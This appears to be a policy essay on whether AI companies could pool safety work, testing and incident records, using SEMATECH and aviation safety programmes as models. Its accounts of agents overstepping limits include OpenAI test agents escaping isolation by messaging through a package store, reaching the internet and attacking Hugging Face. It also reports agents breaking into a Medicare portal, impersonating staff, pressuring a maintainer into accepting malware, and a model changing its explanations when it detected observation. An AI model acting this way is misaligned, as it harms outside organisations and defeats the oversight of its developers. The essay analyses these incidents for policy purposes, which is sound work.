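### A laboratory, a data pool or a joint model

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum. He argues that AI companies, universities and non-profits duplicate one another's work while basic research gets too little support. His consortium would pay for tests of what models can do and for research into alternatives to today's large language models. Companies would contribute substantial funding, anyone could use the results, and the consortium would close once its work was done.

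Companies could share the tests fairly easily, much as chipmakers shared methods for testing machines. But they would compete on a successor to large language models, so they would have as much reason to withhold research on it as chipmakers had to withhold their process recipes.

Frazier also writes that economists put the return on SEMATECH at between $1.40 and $2.80. These figures probably come from Irwin and Klenow's worked example of a member's savings, which shows how a consortium could pay off but doesn't measure SEMATECH's actual return.

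Advocates of the aviation model want AI companies to share records of what went wrong. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has pointed to the airlines as proof that rivals can do this under existing law. In a pool like ASIAS, analysts would search many companies' incidents and near-misses for patterns that no single company could see. In 2026, for example, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic each got into a real computer system without permission, and all three companies blamed a misconfigured test environment with a live internet connection, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A prompt report from one of them might have led the other two to check their own tests.

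The most ambitious proposal is for governments and companies to build frontier models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and private companies would jointly buy a large cluster of AI chips and train a frontier model on it, starting with a pilot project. The American government would probably make the decisions. Allies and companies could raise objections, and leave if they were dissatisfied with the response. If the pilot went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

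Under Belfield's proposal, members would share the product itself, which none of the four older consortia attempted. The nearest precedent is U.S. Memories, a joint chip-making venture that collapsed before building its factory. Belfield compares his proposal to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft that several countries developed together. He assumes that training will become too expensive for all but a few companies, and accepts that the idea would be much less attractive otherwise.

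### Did one company's accident hurt the others?

Airlines worked together on safety because one airline's crash could frighten passengers away from all of them. The AI industry had several accidents in 2026, and the most alarming was the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. They also found a way onto the internet, where one came across exposed login details for Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI called the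 episode a "warning shot" for the whole AI community.

The clearest burden OpenAI's accidents have placed on other developers so far is regulation, which came from a different break-in. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The federal government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). They would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

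It is less clear that the accidents have reduced public support for the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll alone had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, so the rise could easily be chance. Customers don't seem to have left either, as OpenAI's reported revenue figures rose between August and late September.

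A worse accident might have a much larger effect. Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, although no German company had caused it (IPS Journal, *Tech’s own goal*). AI companies could face a similar reaction because they need permits for data centres and the trust of business customers. But other countries kept their nuclear plants running after Fukushima, so one disaster doesn't always destroy an industry.

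The accidents have brought some cooperation. OpenAI called for industry-wide safeguards, and it has been working with Google and Anthropic on the planned Standards Authority, which would set rules for reporting incidents. The accidents may not have prompted that plan, because Demis Hassabis proposed such a body in the same month as the attack. The public has learned about most accidents one company at a time. Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times).

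Shared harm may not hold the industry together, because AI customers may be better than airline passengers at telling companies apart. A bank choosing an AI supplier can study test results and ask why a company's agents escaped. OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions, while the other three companies said they had left access open by mistake, and a salesperson could use that difference to win customers. In the two-firm model, a company gains from its rival's accident if the accident drives more customers away from the rival than from the market as a whole. For now, though, none of the four companies can claim a clean record.

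### What a rival can learn from safety research

SEMATECH's members could share machines without giving away the recipes for using them. Some AI safety research separates from the product just as neatly.

Methods for isolating agents during a test are a good example. A company that learns that agents can use a package store to leave each other messages can close the same gap in its own network, but it learns nothing about how to train a better model. After the attack, OpenAI announced that it would restrict internet access, isolate its test environments more strictly and monitor models' written reasoning more closely. Competitors could copy these precautions for free, and OpenAI lost very little by describing them.

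Methods for training an agent to stay within its instructions are much harder to share. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in an internal OpenAI safety test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 3.4%. Anyone worried about agents breaking into websites would want every developer to know how OpenAI reduced the rate. But customers prefer an agent that does what they ask, so the method also helps OpenAI sell its models.

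Even a safety test can help a competitor. A developer can use a good test of whether a model can find software flaws to learn which kinds of training make it better at this, and many customers would pay for that ability.

However, AI companies arguably can't keep their methods to themselves for long anyway. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If rivals catch up that quickly, a company gives up little by sharing a training method after a few months' delay. SEMATECH's members kept a head start of six to nine months on new machines and still thought the arrangement worthwhile. But a company with a lead of only four months may be unwilling to give up any of it. A delay also leaves competitors' models less safe in the meantime, and a resulting accident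 could hurt everyone.

### Money, and the people worth sending

SEMATECH's members were bound to pay dues and, after a poor start, lent it good engineers. The Frontier Model Forum's published criteria don't set an amount for dues.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford dues like SEMATECH's on their reported revenue. But both companies still spend more cash than they take in, so a joint programme would have to compete with chips and data centres for money.

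A joint AI laboratory may find it harder to recruit good people. An AI researcher who left their company for two years, as many of SEMATECH's engineers did, would miss several generations of models. Belfield also notes that much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares, which gives staff a personal stake in their employer's success but not in a joint laboratory's. Short projects may suit the field better. For example, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings the following month.

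Frazier wants his consortium to be temporary, whereas William Spencer thought stable funding helped make SEMATECH work. A renewable fixed term could satisfy both, and the Structural Genomics Consortium already signs members for five-year terms. But safety research has no obvious end while companies keep releasing more capable models.

AI companies may not need a joint laboratory, since they already employ safety researchers who publish some of their work. This is cheaper and quicker than negotiating a common programme, but a company under pressure to ship a product can move those researchers to other work, just when other companies might want the safety research to continue.

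### Who could hold the records?

MITRE can hold US airlines' records because it doesn't compete with them. No organisation has a comparable position in AI. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, and OpenAI's four assessors work inside one company on terms it largely sets.

Independent testers are obvious candidates for a neutral operator, but some have had accidents of their own. Meta said that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents were in a safety evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. While the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos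 5, the model invented identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

MITRE doesn't face this danger, because a database of past flights can't operate an aircraft. It would therefore make sense to give the records to an organisation that doesn't run the models.

The operator would also need records from the likely victims. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May, almost two months before the main attack in July, and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had received the files and OpenAI had been running the agents, but it took an outsider to spot the connection. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if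 it had caught this behaviour in May. He may be right, although he and the other researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the May probing had led to a breach.

Removing names from the records would protect AI companies much less than it protects airlines, because there are only a few frontier developers and their agents have recognisable habits. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said that the May activity matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". AI companies that report accidents would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

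### Australia's plans, and what happens to a company that reports

American aviation law largely protects airlines and pilots from punishment based on the mistakes they report. The Australian government has so far promised penalties for AI companies but no such protection.

The government's proposals would require frontier AI companies to keep security controls in place, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the government "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce these duties. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a reportable incident or "rapidly".

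On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare break-in, including two that work against each other. One is to explore ways of protecting companies that report incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities. The other is to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

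Suppose a company notices that its agents have found a way around a barrier but haven't yet harmed anyone. If it reports this and an agent later breaks into a hospital's network, prosecutors could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that had never looked for the problem might have an easier defence. Unless such reports are protected, an offence that depends on what a company knew could discourage companies from searching their own records.

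A parliamentary committee has since recommended a partial answer. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a rule under which regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had been required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. Parliament has not enacted any of this, and it is unclear whether the protection would cover criminal prosecutions or lawsuits by people whose data an agent had taken.

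There is a reasonable case against protecting the companies from punishment. A pilot who reports landing in the wrong place has usually made an honest mistake that could have killed them, whereas a company that releases an AI agent too early may have knowingly put other people at risk for money. American aviation law doesn't protect crimes or deliberate acts, and an AI law would need a similar exception. But a purely punitive law has a weakness too, because the government can only demand reports of what a company has noticed.

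### What could AI companies count?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80%, and everyone agreed on what a fatal accident was. AI companies don't yet have an equivalent, and counts of AI accidents differ enormously.

The firm Manifold Security has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have been investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Many of these happened in internal tests, and most are not known to have harmed anyone outside.

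A simple count also makes companies look worse the more they test. If a model tries to escape in 1.5% of runs, a company that tests it 200,000 times will record about 3,000 attempts. Doubling the number of tests would raise the count to about 6,000, though the model would be no more dangerous.

Aviation avoids this by dividing accidents by departures. AI companies can calculate rates too, but test runs vary far more than departures do. The 1.5% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5.5, in tests designed so that the model could not finish the task without escaping. With easier tasks, the rate would probably have been much lower. Companies would need a common set of tests before anyone could compare their rates.

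Unlike aircraft, models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected that it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the study.

Break-ins by AI models at outside organisations are probably the closest equivalent to a plane crash. They have a victim who can confirm what happened, and they are harder to dispute than a model's intentions. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. A target could be to reduce the number of outside systems that agents break into per million hours of work. Independent auditors would search the logs so that a company couldn't improve its score by searching less.

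Companies could adopt a target for how quickly they report incidents even sooner. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. A rule that companies must warn an affected organisation within a week would be easy to check, but a company could meet it while its agents broke into more systems every month.

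None of these measures covers the dangers that worry many researchers most, such as a model that helps someone start an epidemic or permanently escapes human control. These events have not happened yet, so the industry cannot set a target of reducing them by 80%. Airlines had a milder version of this problem once crashes became rare, and they began tracking unstable approaches and false alarms instead. They knew from decades of crashes which small events tended to come before one, but AI companies have to guess which events would be warning signs.

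### A government that pays or compels

SEMATECH had government funding, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had a regulator that could order airlines to act. The largest AI companies don't need a subsidy, but public money could still fund research they would not choose themselves. The European Commission struggled to get such research from the Innovative Medicines Initiative when drug companies had to commit their staff first.

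Governments' power to compel AI companies varies by country. The White House accord of September is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans said federal officials should have a major role in setting safety standards.

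Belfield suggests that governments let a company gather the huge number of advanced chips needed for a frontier model only if it accepts oversight. This could work because many steps in making the chips depend on just one to three companies worldwide. Losing access to chips would be a stronger threat than a fine, because the company would then have no model to sell.

A government that can compel companies to act may still have the wrong aims, or have authority over only part of the industry. The American government regards AI as a race with China, which gives it a reason to avoid rules that slow its own companies. Australia can set conditions for selling a model there, but it can't easily inspect a laboratory in California. The parliamentary committee hopes that the international network of AI safety institutes could carry out such inspections on Australia's behalf. A developer could also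 stay out of a small market rather than meet its conditions. A regulator may also fail to act on the evidence it has, as the aviation regulator did with flights near Reagan National Airport.

### Developers outside the club

The FAA regulates every American airline, but the Frontier Model Forum can't impose rules on xAI or any Chinese developer. Open-weight models add another difficulty because people can change them after release. Some people distribute "abliterated" versions after removing the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this doesn't make a model more capable, but does make it answer questions it used to refuse.

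If Mozilla's estimate is right and a closed American model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model may have a similar one by May. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap, and the gap for any particular ability could be larger or smaller. Still, developers of closed models should probably expect their safeguards to delay wider access to such an ability by months rather than years. They could use that time to warn those who would have to defend against it, such as software makers whose products it could break.

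They could also publish precautions that outsiders can use, such as ways of isolating agents. Some of these would have readers in China, where ByteDance has set up a team to study safety risks from more capable models. Publishing won't work for jailbreaks and other findings that would help attackers, and a consortium that keeps those to itself leaves outsiders exposed.

### Faster products and unseen dangers

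The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could spend years on a problem because the aircraft it studied would still be flying when the work was done. AI companies replace their models within months. By the time a committee agreed on how to fix a flaw in one model, the developer might have withdrawn that model, and the next one might have a different flaw. Joint work on test environments, monitoring and reporting is less likely to be wasted because these outlast any one model.

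Short product cycles also have an advantage. Airlines needed years to fit terrain warnings to their fleets, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for all its customers at once. In the Team's formula, the share of the fleet covered can go from zero to 100% in a day. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that others have downloaded.

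AI companies also have to prepare for accidents that haven't happened, so they can't rank dangers by how many people each has killed. The Boeing 737 MAX's fault was easier to find in its design than in pooled flight data. Similarly, pooling AI incidents may help companies prevent more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but to find unfamiliar dangers they would have to look at training methods and pre-release tests, which are the records they least want competitors to see.

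### Whose interests does safety serve?

Many people suspect that the leading companies want safety rules partly to protect themselves from cheaper competitors. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce rivals, were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as those models were undercutting American ones on price.

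Loke also believes the companies are worried about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, shares that view but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". People can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the remedy that hurts their competitors most. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. Flick agrees that open-weight models carry real risks, because it is hard to prevent misuse once anyone can download them.

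One test of a proposal's sincerity is who bears its cost. OpenAI bore most of the cost when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. That is better evidence of sincerity than a request for limits on Chinese models, which would cost OpenAI nothing and might win it customers.

The suspicion also applies to some kinds of cooperation much more than others. If companies publish a way to keep agents off the internet, a small developer gains a precaution and loses nothing. But companies that write a test every developer must pass before selling a model can make that test expensive for newcomers to pass. An independent board would reduce that danger, though its members would still depend on the largest companies for much of their information.

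### The six conditions side by side

| Condition | Older case | State in AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | Airlines, which all feared losing passengers after any crash | Australia plans rules for every frontier developer after an OpenAI break-in; the effect on public opinion and sales is unclear |
| Results that companies can share without helping rivals compete | SEMATECH, whose members shared machines but not process recipes | Isolating agents during tests is easy to share; training them to follow instructions also improves the product |
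| Lasting money and good staff | SEMATECH, with binding dues and engineers on loan | The companies have ample revenue, but the Forum's published criteria set no amount for dues; long loans of staff suit a fast-moving field badly |
| A neutral operator and protection for those who report | ASIAS, with records held by MITRE and limits on punishment | Developers own the Forum; an Australian committee has recommended protection, but it is not law |
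| A measurable target | The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with its goal of an 80% cut in fatal accidents | Counts run from 59 public incidents to tens of thousands under investigation; companies have no agreed measure |
| A government that pays or can compel | SEMATECH's federal grants and the FAA's binding orders | The EU has legal duties, Australia has proposed them, and the White House accord is voluntary |
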